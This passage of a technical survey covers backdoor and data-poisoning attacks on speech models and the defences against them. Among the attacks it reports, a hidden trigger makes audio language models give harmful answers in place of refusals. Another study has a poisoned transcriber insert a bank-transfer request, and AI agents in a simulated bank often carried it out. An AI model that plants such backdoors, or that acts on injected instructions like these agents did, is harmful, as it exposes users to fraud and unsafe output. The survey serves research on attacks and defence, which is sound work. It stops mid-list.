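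Guo and colleagues fine-tuned six existing models on poisoned data and enrolled 310 people who were not in that data. The attack succeeded for 70.7% to 100% of them, depending on the model and the training method. Of the four models tested at lower poisoning rates, one was immune below 9%, while the other three still accepted the trigger for more than 40% of people at 1%.

However, two of the six models accepted the trigger for 52.2% and 64.1% of people before any poisoning. On the second, poisoning added only 7 to 16 percentage points. An average-sounding voice can apparently pass authentication as many different people on some unpoisoned models.

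The trigger's success may also depend on a low threshold. Guo and colleagues counted any similarity above 0.75 as a success. In one test, poisoned recordings of 500 speakers made the trigger pass for all 921 people enrolled, at an average similarity of 0.92. By the geometry above, the average similarity between two of those people was then at least about 0.92², or 0.85, so the average stranger would have passed without the trigger. The equal error rate can hide this because it uses whatever threshold makes false acceptances and false rejections equally frequent. A bank that tested the poisoned model on its own customers would probably set a higher threshold, and the trigger would succeed less often.

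The comparison with the older clustering attack is also questionable. For their reproduction of that attack, Guo and colleagues list success rates of 63.5% on TIMIT and 52.0% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Zhai and colleagues had reported exactly these figures for TIMIT and VoxCeleb, so the 52.0% probably wasn't measured on LibriSpeech.

In physical tests, Guo and colleagues played the trigger to an iPhone from up to a metre away, and its success rate was mostly above 80% on four models. For phone calls, they prepared the training copies by adding noise, keeping only frequencies from 300 to 3,400 Hz and reducing the precision to 6 bits, so the model learned the trigger roughly as it would sound over a phone line. They then called one phone from another and passed the received sound to the models, not to a real bank's system. They give the success rate as 80% in one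 place and as an average of over 60% in another.

### The attacker's own voice as the trigger

An attacker who controls the training does not need an artificial sound. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network*, added a term to the training objective that rewards similarity between the attacker's recordings and the average vectors of other speakers. Using a fixed set of recordings, the attacker passed as 92.0% of enrolled speakers on TIMIT and 87.4% on VoxCeleb, counting an attack as successful if the system accepted at least one recording. The equal error rate rose from 4.3% to 4.5% on TIMIT and from 12.0% to 14.4% on VoxCeleb.

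Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing some training recordings with the attacker's without changing the training objective, but the best success rate was 36.1%. The stronger version, which changes the objective, therefore suits a dishonest company that trains models for others, but not somebody who can only contribute data. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) showed that a person's natural voice can be the trigger in transcription models too.

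### Tampering with the enrolment

Attackers can also interfere when the customer enrols, without changing the network. *Enrollment-stage Backdoor Attacks on Speaker Recognition Systems via Adversarial Ultrasound* (Li, Ze and colleagues, 2023) describes one such attack, called Tuner. While the customer speaks, a hidden transmitter plays a trigger that people cannot hear, and the system stores a voiceprint of the mixture. The system later accepts either the customer's voice or the trigger.

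The trigger is a combination of a few tones below 4 kHz, carried on ultrasound at 25 kHz. A microphone's response is not exactly proportional to air pressure, and this distortion recreates the low tones inside the device. The trigger therefore survives a sampling rate of 16 kHz, unlike the 21 kHz tone of Koffas and colleagues.

To design a trigger *p* for a victim's speech *x*, Li and colleagues minimised

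−α<sub>1</sub> *s*(*f*(*x* + *p*), *v*<sub>victim</sub>) − α<sub>2</sub> *s*(*f*(*x* + *p*), *v*<sub>trigger</sub>) + α<sub>3</sub> Σ |*a*<sub>*i*</sub>|

where the *a*<sub>*i*</sub> are the volumes of the tones. The first term keeps the mixture close to the victim's clean voiceprint and the second keeps it close to the trigger's. The third removes tones that contribute little, because ultrasound distorts complicated sounds more. During the search, they varied the victim's sentence, the starting time, the loudness and the distance. They did not need to see inside the model, since they could estimate the direction of improvement from its similarity scores.

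A stored voiceprint can match both the victim's voice and the trigger because the similarity thresholds are loose. If the victim's vector and the trigger's are at right angles and the voiceprint lies halfway between them, its similarity to each is cos 45°, or 0.71. This is above the threshold for the main model in the experiments, which was 0.688 on LibriSpeech.

With 12 victims and the trigger mixed digitally, the trigger passed authentication about 96% of the time, and the victims themselves passed about 97% of the time. In rooms of three sizes, with the transmitter one metre from a phone, the trigger passed at least 91.7% of the time. With a power amplifier and an adjusted trigger, it passed 89% of the time at six metres. It worked less well on two of the four phones. Triggers designed on the main model passed at least 97% of the time on four of six other networks, but only 41% of the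 time on a much larger one.

Tuner needs no access to the training data, but the attacker has to aim a transmitter at the device during enrolment, with nothing in the way. The attacker also needs recordings of the victim and a copy of the system to query. Each trigger works for only one victim, and it may stop working if the system keeps updating the voiceprint. An attacker with recordings could more easily play them through an ordinary loudspeaker, although this would be audible, unlike Tuner. When Li and colleagues did this with people's own speech, the average similarity was above the threshold on all four models they tried.

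Tuner is not a backdoor attack by the definition used for images, because nobody tampers with the training. Attacks on training change *f* in the rule *s*(*f*(*x*), *v*) > *T*, whereas Tuner changes the voiceprint *v*. Li and colleagues call it a backdoor because the result looks the same to the victim, whose system works normally until somebody plays the trigger. Deleting the voiceprint and enrolling again removes Tuner's effect, but a backdoored network remains open to the attacker however often its customers enrol, and it can expose all of them. Tuner is closer to an adversarial example aimed at the enrolment, since the attacker optimises a sound against a clean model.

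### Impersonating someone the model already knows

In closed-set identification, the target is a class in the training data, so the image recipe works again. Fortier and colleagues used it to impersonate up to 50 people with one model. Their triggers were clicks from objects such as pens and keyboards, each lasting 220 milliseconds and placed at a random point in the recording. For each target, they chose 250 other speakers (100 in the 50-target test), added that target's click to 20% of their recordings and labelled these with the target's name. The dataset was VoxCeleb2, with 5,994 speakers. The following results are for clicks about as loud as the average speech:

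| Targets | Poisoning rate (share of all training recordings) | Average attack success rate | Range across targets | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | – | 92.2% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 97.5% | – | 92.1% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 83.7% | 79.3–90.3% | 92.1% |
| 10 | 8.2% | 72.3% | 53.8–93.8% | 92.0% |
| 20 | 16.6% | 75.4% | 53.2–93.3% | 91.6% |
| 50 | 16.6% | 66.0% | 50.3–93.2% | 91.1% |

The volume of the clicks also varied during training, from about half to twice the energy of the speech. With one target, the quietest clicks then succeeded 84.8% of the time and the loudest 93.3%. The model rarely confused the clicks with one another. When all 20 targets shared a single click, it picked the intended person only 5.1% of the time and one of the other 19 94.7% of the time, about what a random choice among the 20 would give.

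The attacker needs to alter and relabel only part of the data and does not need to know anything about the network. All the triggers were digital, so the experiment does not show whether clicking a real pen near a microphone would work as a trigger.

Fortier and colleagues then tried the same approach on verification, using the most similar-sounding training speaker in place of the victim. For the 20 closest pairs among 1,211 enrolled speakers, with similarities of 0.75 to 0.98, several triggers succeeded more than 90% of the time, though some failed. For pairs with similarities of 0.33 to 0.73, most triggers succeeded less than 20% of the time. Most people's closest match in the training data scored 0.50 to 0.70, so the attack threatens few customers of a verification system.

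Cai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Modulation-Based Backdoors* (2026), illustrate their attack with a stranger at a bank, but their experiments also have fixed target speakers from the training data. They poisoned 5% of that data by changing the speech itself. One trigger makes the voice swell and fade three times per clip. For a clip of duration *d*, the altered speech is

*y*(*t*) = [1.15 + 0.85 sin(2π · 3*t*/*d*)] · *x*(*t*)

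so the multiplier moves between 0.3 and 2.0. The other trigger uses a slow wave whose own frequency rises from 1 to 4 Hz, falls back and rises again. Cai and colleagues say that this wave changes the frequency of the speech, but they also describe the operation as multiplication, which would change the loudness.

| Trigger | Digital | Over the air, average | Clips judged natural by 30 listeners |
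|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude modulation | 94.8–98.0% | 81% | 96.6% |
| Frequency modulation | 97.1–99.2% | 83% | 90.6% |

The digital figures cover four networks and two datasets, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.8 percentage points. For the physical test, a computer loudspeaker played the altered speech in an ordinary room at conversational volume. With true labels and 9% of the samples poisoned, the attack's success rate averaged 76% for amplitude and 77% for frequency.

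The amplitude trigger did worse when another laboratory tested it. In *GDBACK*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same modulation settings and poisoning rate, and the trigger succeeded 61% to 98% of the time. The largest gap was on the RawNet3 network with LibriSpeech, where it succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 97% originally. Their choice of speakers and three-second clips may account for some of the difference.

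Xiong and colleagues' own trigger is a filter that delays frequencies around 4 kHz without making any frequency louder or quieter. The filter has ten identical stages, each with a setting *r* of 0.9. At 4 kHz, each stage delays the sound by about (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*) = 19 samples, so all ten delay it by about 190 samples, or 12 milliseconds at a sampling rate of 16 kHz. With 5% of all training clips poisoned, the digital trigger succeeded 94.7% to 99.7% of the time on closed sets of 251 speakers. When the researchers reversed the delay, success on one network fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, which shows that the network had learned to respond to the delay.

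They also played 200 altered clips per network from a smartphone to a computer one metre away. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 96.5% on one network and from 96% to 78% on RawNet3, which takes raw waveforms as input. On the third network it was 99%, slightly above the digital result. As with pitch and timbre, the attacker has to process the speech before playing it.

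## What changes when the model transcribes or answers speech?

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so an attacker can only make it pick a different one. A transcription model writes text, one word or part of a word at a time. The probability it gives to a text *y* = *y*<sub>1</sub> … *y*<sub>*n*</sub> for a recording *x* is

P(*y* | *x*) = ∏ P(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *x*)

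Training on the pair (*x*, *y*) raises this probability for any *y*. The attacker can therefore replace the pair with (*A*(*x*), *g*(*y*)), where *g* is any rule for rewriting the true text. The attacker can dictate the transcript by having *g* always return the same sentence, or reverse the transcript's meaning by having *g* insert a "not". In a model that answers spoken questions, *y* is the answer, and *g* can turn a refusal into a harmful reply.

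In an early example, *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) imagined a laboratory that fine-tunes Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, to control a robotic vehicle. Seven people recorded 100 commands each. The researchers added a finger snap, a car horn, a forklift's reversing alarm or the noise of a hydraulic lift to some of the recordings, and a phrase such as "shut down" or "move forward and stop" to the matching transcripts. The smallest version of Whisper, trained with 5% of the samples poisoned, transcribed the phrase about 90% of the time when the sound came just before or after speech. Longer phrases worked about as well as short ones, and the word error rate on clean speech changed by less than half a percentage point.

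Most of the sounds also worked when nobody was speaking, so the model could transcribe a car horn alone as a command. The exception was the hydraulic lift, which worked barely 60% of the time. Bartolini and colleagues had added clips of industrial background noise with empty transcripts to the training data, and they suspect that the lift sounded too much like those clips.

### Inside a speech language model

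A speech language model can answer questions about a recording as well as transcribe it. It usually has three parts:

1. An audio encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, each describing a short stretch of sound.
2. A projection module, or connector, converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words.
3. A language model reads the converted vectors together with a written prompt, such as "What is the emotion of the speaker?", and writes the answer.

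Developers often download the encoder and the language model ready-made, so an attacker may be able to tamper with only one part. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) built a small model of this kind from the speech encoder WavLM, a three-layer connector and a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. They poisoned its parts separately to find out which one matters most.

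They first poisoned all three parts together. The trigger was a 220-millisecond typewriter click, about as loud as the speech. They selected 5% of the training recordings for transcription and 7.5% for the other tasks, and altered those that did not already have the target label. The transcription data came from audiobooks, the emotion data from 91 actors reading 12 sentences in six moods, and the gender and age data from online videos. They also repeated the attack with other encoders:

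| Task | Attacker's chosen output | WavLM | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | "This is a malicious sentence." | 99.2% | 93.9% | 93.4% |
| Emotion | angry | 93.7% | 74.1% | 99.4% |
| Gender | female | 94.4% | 75.4% | 96.3% |
| Age | 25 | 94.2% | 51.8% | 90.1% |

For transcription, a single click did not work as a trigger because a transcript depends on every part of the recording, and one click affects only the sound around it. Fortier and colleagues had to repeat the click every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. The poisoned WavLM model had a word error rate of 2.1% on clean audiobooks, compared with 2.5% for the unpoisoned model. For emotion recognition, repeating the click lowered the attack's success rate by about 10%.

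They then exposed only one part to poisoned data, or took one part from the fully poisoned model and trained the other two on clean data:

| Source of the backdoor | Transcription | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Only the encoder trained on poisoned data | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Only the connector trained on poisoned data | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Only the language model trained on poisoned data | 0.0% | 57.1% |
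| Poisoned encoder reused, the rest trained on clean data | 0.0% | 63.5% |
| Poisoned connector reused, the rest trained on clean data | 0.0% | 19.1% |
| Poisoned language model reused, the rest trained on clean data | 0.0% | 17.2% |

The encoder is the only part that can carry both backdoors almost on its own. But the attack still succeeded 91.0% of the time on both tasks when the researchers kept the encoder clean and poisoned the other two parts. The clean encoder must have passed on enough of the click for the later parts to learn it. Some of the lowest emotion figures may reflect ordinary mistakes, since these models also misjudge many clean recordings.

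Training the other two parts on clean data removed the backdoors for transcription, gender and age, but not the one for emotion. To see why, Fortier and colleagues compared the vectors for the same recording with and without clicks. In the transcription attack, the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.62 after the poisoned encoder, but were almost identical after the cleanly trained connector. In the emotion attack, the similarity after the connector was only 0.93, so a trace of the click remained. The researchers suggest that clean data strongly contradicts a false transcript but contradicts a false emotion label less, because an actor meant to sound afraid could plausibly sound angry. This hypothesis is based on one trigger and one target per task.

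Yun and colleagues put a siren backdoor in an encoder, and it survived in a transcription system built on that encoder, but it only spoils the output. An attacker who supplies only the encoder can probably garble a transcript much more easily than control its wording.

### Switching off a refusal

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, tried to make that refusal depend on how a request sounds. They built a benchmark, AudioSafe, with 2,000 items in nine categories: harassment, child abuse, malware, physical harm, politics, privacy, fraud, economic harm and hacking. A backdoored model should refuse these requests, as a normal model should, unless the recording contains the trigger.

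The researchers added a trigger to 5% of the AudioSafe training data and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. They also mixed in 1,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. The triggers were faster or slower speech, an emotional tone, background noise, a particular accent and a change of volume. They attacked three audio language models, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, and tested them on AudioSafe and on three older sets of harmful requests. Averaged over the models, the results were:

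| Trigger | Harmful answers with trigger, AudioSafe | Harmful answers with trigger, older sets | Refusals without trigger, AudioSafe | Refusals without trigger, older sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 97.7% |
| Emotion | 100% | 95.8% | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| Noise | 88.7% | 95.1% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 37.7% | 98.9% | 63.5% |
| Volume | 4.9% | 3.7% | 89.6% | 75.1% |

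The older sets make the first three results more convincing, because the models had not trained on those requests. The accent backdoor was much less selective. On two of the older sets, the models gave harmful answers to just over half of the requests with the accent, but they also failed to refuse about 45% of those without it. (The two figures are not exactly comparable, since a model can fail to refuse and still say nothing harmful.)

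The poisoning would be hard to notice during training, because the training loss followed almost the same curve as with clean data. Emotional tone was the trigger that needed the least poisoning, with a success rate above 90% when 3% of the data was poisoned. When volume was the trigger, the success rate stayed below 6.2% at every poisoning rate tested.

Lin and colleagues conclude that current audio encoders are not very sensitive to volume. This is plausible given the usual input format, the log-mel spectrogram. Multiplying a waveform by α multiplies the energy in every mel band by α², which adds the constant 2 log α to every value in the spectrogram and leaves its pattern unchanged. Speech encoders also train on recordings of very different loudness, and they do better if loudness doesn't affect their output. Faster speech, by contrast, changes how many of the encoder's vectors each word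 takes up, and background noise adds a pattern of its own.

If a model can't detect a trigger, its training examples amount to similar requests with many refusals and a few harmful answers. It should therefore mostly keep refusing, which is roughly what happened when volume was the trigger. But a failed trigger doesn't prove that the encoder discards the information. The language model may not have learned to use it, or the change may have been too small. Training a simple classifier to recover the property from the encoder's output would be a more direct test.

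### One person's voice as the trigger

In *You Are the Trigger*, researchers at Imperial College London ran that test for speaker identity. They report that a linear classifier could recognize one person's speech from the output of Whisper's encoder with about 98% accuracy, although transcription doesn't need that information. They used the person's natural voice as the trigger. The attacker doesn't have to alter the speech, as they would with the pitch and timbre triggers, because the victim activates the backdoor by talking.

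The attack fine-tunes the model in two phases:

1. Make the speaker's identity more prominent. The researchers attached a temporary classifier to Whisper's encoder and trained the model on audiobooks by 251 speakers, minimising *L*<sub>transcription</sub> + 0.3 *L*<sub>speaker</sub>. The second term penalises errors in naming the speaker. They then removed the classifier. Audio language models have no such attachment, so they learned to write the speaker's label instead.
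2. Link one voice to the attacker's output. The researchers took two minutes of real recordings of the target and used a voice-cloning model to generate another 18. They gave these clips false transcripts and mixed them with correctly transcribed speech by other people.

In the simplest version, the false transcript was always "I am hacked". The targets were the voices of five actors, and all the test clips were real recordings from sessions that the researchers had not used in training. With Judi Dench as the target, the medium-sized Whisper produced the phrase for 90.2% of her clips and 1.7% of other people's. Parakeet, a transcription model from Nvidia, produced it for 97.0% of her clips and none of the other speakers'.

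The success rate varied greatly between voices, models and training runs. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over three runs:

| Target voice | Whisper, medium | Whisper, large | Qwen2.5-Omni, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judi Dench | 90.2 ± 14.3% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| Michael Sheen | 67.7 ± 6.6% | 91.7% | 3.8% |
| Ryan Gosling | 61.5 ± 17.6% | 88.7% | 26.8% |
| Naomi Watts | 53.2 ± 11.5% | 70.7% | 43.1% |
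| Dev Patel | 49.9 ± 25.1% | 96.0% | 8.5% |

The voices rank differently as triggers from model to model. Patel's voice was the weakest trigger on the medium Whisper model and the second strongest on the large one, so the results do not simply reflect how distinctive each voice is. Dench was the study's main target, and her results are not typical. On the Qwen model, the other four voices averaged about 21%.

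Restricting Dench's clips to telephone frequencies lowered the average success rate on the medium Whisper model to 53.2%, with a standard deviation of 49.0 points. With three runs, a spread that large means the backdoor almost always worked in one run and almost never in another. An attacker would therefore have to test each tampered model before releasing it. Moderate noise and echo lowered the success rate less, to 81.4% and 83.5%.

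People with similar voices can set off the backdoor by accident. When Watts was the target, the medium Whisper wrote the phrase for 10.9% of clips from the 16 speakers whose voices were closest to hers. The Qwen models were less selective and also misfired on FLEURS, a standard set of read sentences, none of which came from the target. The smaller Qwen2.5-Omni (3 billion parameters) wrote "I am hacked" for 26.1% of the clips and the larger one for 19.5%.

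Adding cloned speech to two minutes of real speech raised the attack's success rate on the medium Whisper model from 72.6% to 90.2%. Using four or six minutes of real speech within the same 20-minute total made almost no difference. An attacker would therefore have no trouble finding enough recordings of a public figure.

### Reversing a sentence

The researchers also trained Whisper to reverse the meaning of what Dench said by inserting or removing a "not". This is harder to learn than a fixed phrase because the right change depends on the sentence. The change also affects only a word or two, so the researchers gave errors on those words 50 times the usual weight.

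The model made the intended change in 35.0% of the clips where one was possible. An untampered model scored 3.4% on the same measure, presumably through ordinary transcription errors. Without the first training phase, the success rate was 12.6%. For the fixed phrase, with equal amounts of training, the success rate was about 84% with or without that phase, but the model that skipped it made more mistakes on clean speech.

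The tampering made transcription worse, most of all in the version that reverses sentences. The word error rates on clean speech for the medium Whisper were:

| Test set | Original model | "I am hacked" backdoor | Reversed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 3.5% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Read sentences (FLEURS) | 6.7% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| European Parliament speeches (VoxPopuli) | 12.5% | 16.2% | 20.4% |

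The model lost the least accuracy on audiobooks, possibly because its training data included them. A buyer who tested only on audiobooks could easily miss the damage, but a comparison with the original Whisper on other speech would reveal it. Parakeet lost much less accuracy, at most 1.6 percentage points on any of the three sets.

### From a false transcript to a bank transfer

Many voice assistants first transcribe speech and then pass the text to a separate language model, which may be able to act on it. To test an attack on such systems, the Imperial researchers trained the medium Whisper and the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to transcripts of Dench's speech. They gave the transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank as if they were the user's instructions and checked whether each agent made the transfer.

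Whisper added the request to 93.2% of Dench's clips and 1.7% of other people's. For Qwen, the figures were 77.4% and 3.3%. The next table covers only transcripts that contained the request:

| Agent | Transfers with Whisper's transcripts | Transfers with Qwen's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |

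Multiplying these rates by the share of transcripts that contain the request gives an estimate of the risk each time Dench speaks. With Whisper, the risk is roughly 77% for Opus and 45% for Haiku. GPT-4o's result with Whisper is particularly uncertain, with a standard deviation of 40.7 points over three runs. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer agents may behave differently.

The agents were not backdoored, and they received the request as part of the user's message. They had only the text, so they could not check it against the recording. A user who read the transcript before the agent acted would see the extra sentence, and a system that asked for confirmation before moving money would give the user another chance to stop the transfer. The reversed sentences would be harder to catch, since a missing "not" is easy to overlook.

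### Retraining on clean speech

Fine-tuning on clean speech can remove the voice backdoor even if the developer doesn't know it is there. The Imperial researchers retrained tampered models on parliamentary speeches, on clips from VoxCeleb without the target speaker, and on VoxCeleb clips that included the target. They then measured how often the target's voice still produced "I am hacked":

| Model and target | Before | Parliamentary speeches | VoxCeleb without target | VoxCeleb with target |
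|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, medium: Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper, medium: Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, 3 billion: Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, 3 billion: Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Retraining Whisper on almost any clean speech removed the backdoor, so the attack on Whisper mainly threatens people who use a tampered copy without further training. The Qwen backdoor disappeared completely only when the retraining data included correctly transcribed recordings of the target's own voice. A defender who doesn't know who the target is can't count on having such recordings. The experiment covers only two voices, and it does not explain why the backdoor for Watts's voice lasted longer than the one for Patel's, or why the backdoor was harder to remove from Qwen than from Whisper.

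## How can a backdoor in a speech model be detected or removed?

Retraining on clean data removed the voice backdoor described in *You Are the Trigger* from Whisper, but often only weakened it in Qwen. This defence also requires access to change the model's weights. A company that trains its own model can also search the training data for poisoned clips. A customer of a commercial speech service may see only the predicted label, in which case the only option is to check each recording before trusting the answer.

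Researchers developed most of these methods for images, and many of them look for a small, fixed patch. Raising a voice by five semitones moves a 120 Hz tone to about 160 Hz and a 200 Hz tone to about 267 Hz, so the change appears in a different part of the spectrogram for each speaker, and it lasts as long as the speech does. Stretching a word shifts almost everything in it. No single patch would reproduce either change when pasted onto other recordings.

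### Filtering the training data

A defender who has the whole training set can try to find the poisoned clips and train without them. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) does this for images. For each label, the defender records the network's internal representation of every example, finds the direction in which these representations vary most, and discards the examples that lie furthest along it.

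*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this method and activation clustering on Speech Commands. The attacker added a quiet clap to about 5,400 clips, 10% of a class of miscellaneous words, and relabelled them "left".

| Filter | Poisoned clips removed | Clean clips removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
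| None | 0% | 0% | 99.75% |
| Random choice | 29.8% | 30.0% | 99.51% |
| Activation clustering | 4.2% | 24.4% | 99.26% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.3% | 43.3% | 99.51% |
| New filter | 99.7% | 5.5% | 0.25% |

Activation clustering did worse than chance, since it removed a larger share of the clean clips than of the poisoned ones. Spectral signatures found most of the poisoned clips but missed about 1,600, and a few dozen are enough for a strong backdoor. Huang and colleagues also tried spectral signatures on their own attack, which uses a partial change of timbre as the trigger, and the poisoned clips scored only slightly higher than the clean ones.

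The new filter ignores the labels at first, because the attacker may have falsified them:

1. Train a network on the sound alone. Two copies of the network receive differently distorted versions of a clip, and one learns to match the other's output.
2. Use this network to turn every clip into a vector, and sort the vectors into 1,000 clusters.
3. Keep the clips that have the most common label in their cluster and discard the rest.
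4. Use the remaining clips to calculate a projection that separates the labels better, then cluster and filter the original data again.

A word with a quiet clap still sounds mostly like that word, so it ends up among similar clips, where the label "left" is out of place. But when the clap was five times louder, the filter removed only 0.02% of the poisoned clips and the attack succeeded 99.51% of the time. The clap probably dominated the vectors, so the poisoned clips formed separate clusters in which "left" was the usual label. An attacker who knows about the filter would only have to turn up the volume, although Thebaud and colleagues did not set out to test this. Attacks with quiet music and a quiet bark also still succeeded 21% and 22% of the time after filtering. Clean-label poisoning should get past the filter too, because it leaves no false labels to find.

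In *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems*, Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2025) check customers' recordings for two kinds of tampering. For the first, they added the raised-pitch trigger, with its short, high-pitched signal, to all ten recordings in 5% of the accounts. The second, targeted poisoning, has no trigger. In another 5% of accounts, they replaced half of each customer's recordings with an attacker's, so that a system trained on them would accept the attacker as the customer.

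The first stage of the defence measures the energy near the expected frequency of the high-pitched signal and marks moments when it is unusually strong. It also gives each recording a score:

score = *w*<sub>1</sub> · pitch + *w*<sub>2</sub> · high-frequency energy + *w*<sub>3</sub> · (pitch variance / pitch) + *w*<sub>4</sub> · (energy variance / energy)

The variance and energy in the last term also refer to the high frequencies. In a second stage, a convolutional network classifies the accounts as legitimate, triggered or attacked.

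The trigger's success rate fell to 4.2% on LibriSpeech, 11.1% on VoxCeleb and 15.2% on the two combined. The network recognised 93% to 95% of targeted poisoning cases. But 32% of the cases it classified as attacked on VoxCeleb, and 24% on LibriSpeech, were something else. The test sets were also small. Five percent of the 204 VoxCeleb test accounts is about ten, so a single missed account could change the success rate by ten percentage points.

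The description of the method appears to contain at least one mistake, since the printed scoring rule classifies an account as legitimate when most of its total score comes from recordings marked as triggered. The larger problem is that Mohammadi and colleagues tuned the first stage to one known trigger. They did not test the method against an attacker who moves the high-pitched signal to another frequency or leaves it out.

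### Repairing or inspecting the model

Someone who has the weights and some clean recordings can fine-tune the model, prune it or search it for a trigger. Fine-tuning results vary greatly. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on 10% of the clean data, their attack still succeeded more than 45% of the time. Mohammadi and colleagues list about the same success rate for the raised-pitch trigger. Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned a speaker-identification model on 5% of the clean training clips for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. Their trigger, which delays frequencies around 4 kHz, worked almost as well as before.

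Fine-tuning a backdoored speech model on more data and for longer can greatly weaken the backdoor. Yun and colleagues normally adapted their backdoored model to transcription with ten hours of labelled speech. When they used at least 80 hours and about 12.8 times as much training time, the word error rate with the siren fell from 98% to below 20%. Planting the backdoor with twice as much data restored some of the attack's effect against fine-tuning on up to 60 hours of speech, but not against larger amounts. The defence is expensive, and many tasks other than transcription don't have that much labelled speech.

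Pruning worked together with fine-tuning in the early test on spoken digits, but it has done badly against the newer triggers. Yun and colleagues measured the word error rate of their transcription system after pruning alone:

| Share pruned | Clean speech | Speech with siren |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 13.9% | 97.2% |
| 40% | 17.9% | 85.6% |
| 60% | 23.4% | 37.3% |

By the time pruning had weakened the backdoor, the system made twice as many mistakes on ordinary speech. Huang and colleagues also found that the attack success rate and clean accuracy fell together. They argue that a complex trigger spread over the recording does not use a separate group of dormant neurons, so pruning cannot remove the backdoor without also damaging speech recognition.

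Xiong and colleagues also tried to reconstruct their trigger with Neural Cleanse, which gives each label an anomaly score and flags scores above 2 as suspicious. The target speaker scored only 1.71, and several other speakers scored as high or higher. The trigger is a delay filter, which changes each part of the waveform according to what came just before it, so a fixed patch cannot imitate it. The backdoor that Yun and colleagues planted has no target label for such methods to find.

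### Testing each input

A defender who can only send recordings to the model can still change them slightly and see how the answer reacts. *STRIP* (2019) introduced a simple version of this for images. It lays several other images over the input and measures how uncertain the model's predictions are, using the average entropy

*H* = −(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*n*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *y*<sub>*n*,*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *y*<sub>*n*,*i*</sub>

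where *y*<sub>*n*,*i*</sub> is the probability of label *i* for the *n*th mixture. If a model hesitates equally between ten words, the entropy is 3.3 bits. If it is 99% sure of one word, the entropy is about 0.1. A strong trigger forces the target label whatever else is in the mixture, so low entropy is suspicious.

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended STRIP to text and sound. On audio, the method missed an average of 3.55% of triggered inputs when the defender accepted a 3% false alarm rate on clean ones. But when Huang and colleagues tried STRIP on their partial timbre trigger, the entropies of clean and triggered clips overlapped too much to tell the clips apart.

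### SpeechGuard

*SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026; first appeared at a conference in 2024) adapts STRIP to speech and then tries to repair the recordings it catches. The defender needs the model's output probabilities and some clean clips.

1. Mix the input *x* with other sounds *p* to get *x* + α*p*, where α = √(Σ*x*² / (10<sup>*q*/10</sup> Σ*p*²)). Xin and Lv set *q* to 10 decibels, so the added sound always has a tenth of the input's energy. Without this adjustment, the same sound could drown out a quiet speaker and barely affect a loud one.
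2. Flag the input if the entropy is below a threshold, which the defender sets using 1,000 clean clips.
3. Turn a flagged input into a spectrogram. A neural network predicts a mask that is 1 wherever speech should be stronger than the trigger and 0 elsewhere.
4. Multiply the spectrogram by the mask, turn it back into sound and give it to the speech model.

The tests covered ten spoken commands and ten spoken digits, with 1% of the training data poisoned. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector missed at most 1.5% of triggered clips on a convolutional network and 2.9% to 16.1% on an LSTM. The masks reduced the attack success rate from at least 98% to between 0.4% and 9.4%. The models then recognised 61% to 95% of the repaired words correctly.

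Results were worst for the random-noise trigger, which is spread across the spectrogram, so masking it also removes speech. Clean clips that went through the noise mask by mistake lost 14 to 36 percentage points of accuracy. The other two triggers were an environmental sound and a 6 kHz tone, which Xin and Lv call ultrasonic although people can hear it.

All three triggers are sounds added to the speech, whereas a trigger that changes the pitch, rhythm or timbre leaves no separate sound for a mask to remove. Training the mask network also requires poisoned clips and matching clean ones, and a defender would normally have only the poisoned clips. Xin and Lv did not test SpeechGuard against an attacker who knows about it and, for example, puts the trigger at the same frequencies as the speech.

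### STEP

*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs only the predicted label and a set of clean recordings. It looks for predictions that are unusually stable or unusually fragile when a recording is altered. Some triggers still produce the target label after another voice is mixed in, while others fail after a little echo or filtering, and the model goes back to the correct label.

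1. Get the model's label for the input.
2. Mix the input with clean utterances, *αx* + (1 − *α*)*x*<sub>rand</sub>, at three values of *α* with five utterances each. For each *α*, record how often the label changes.
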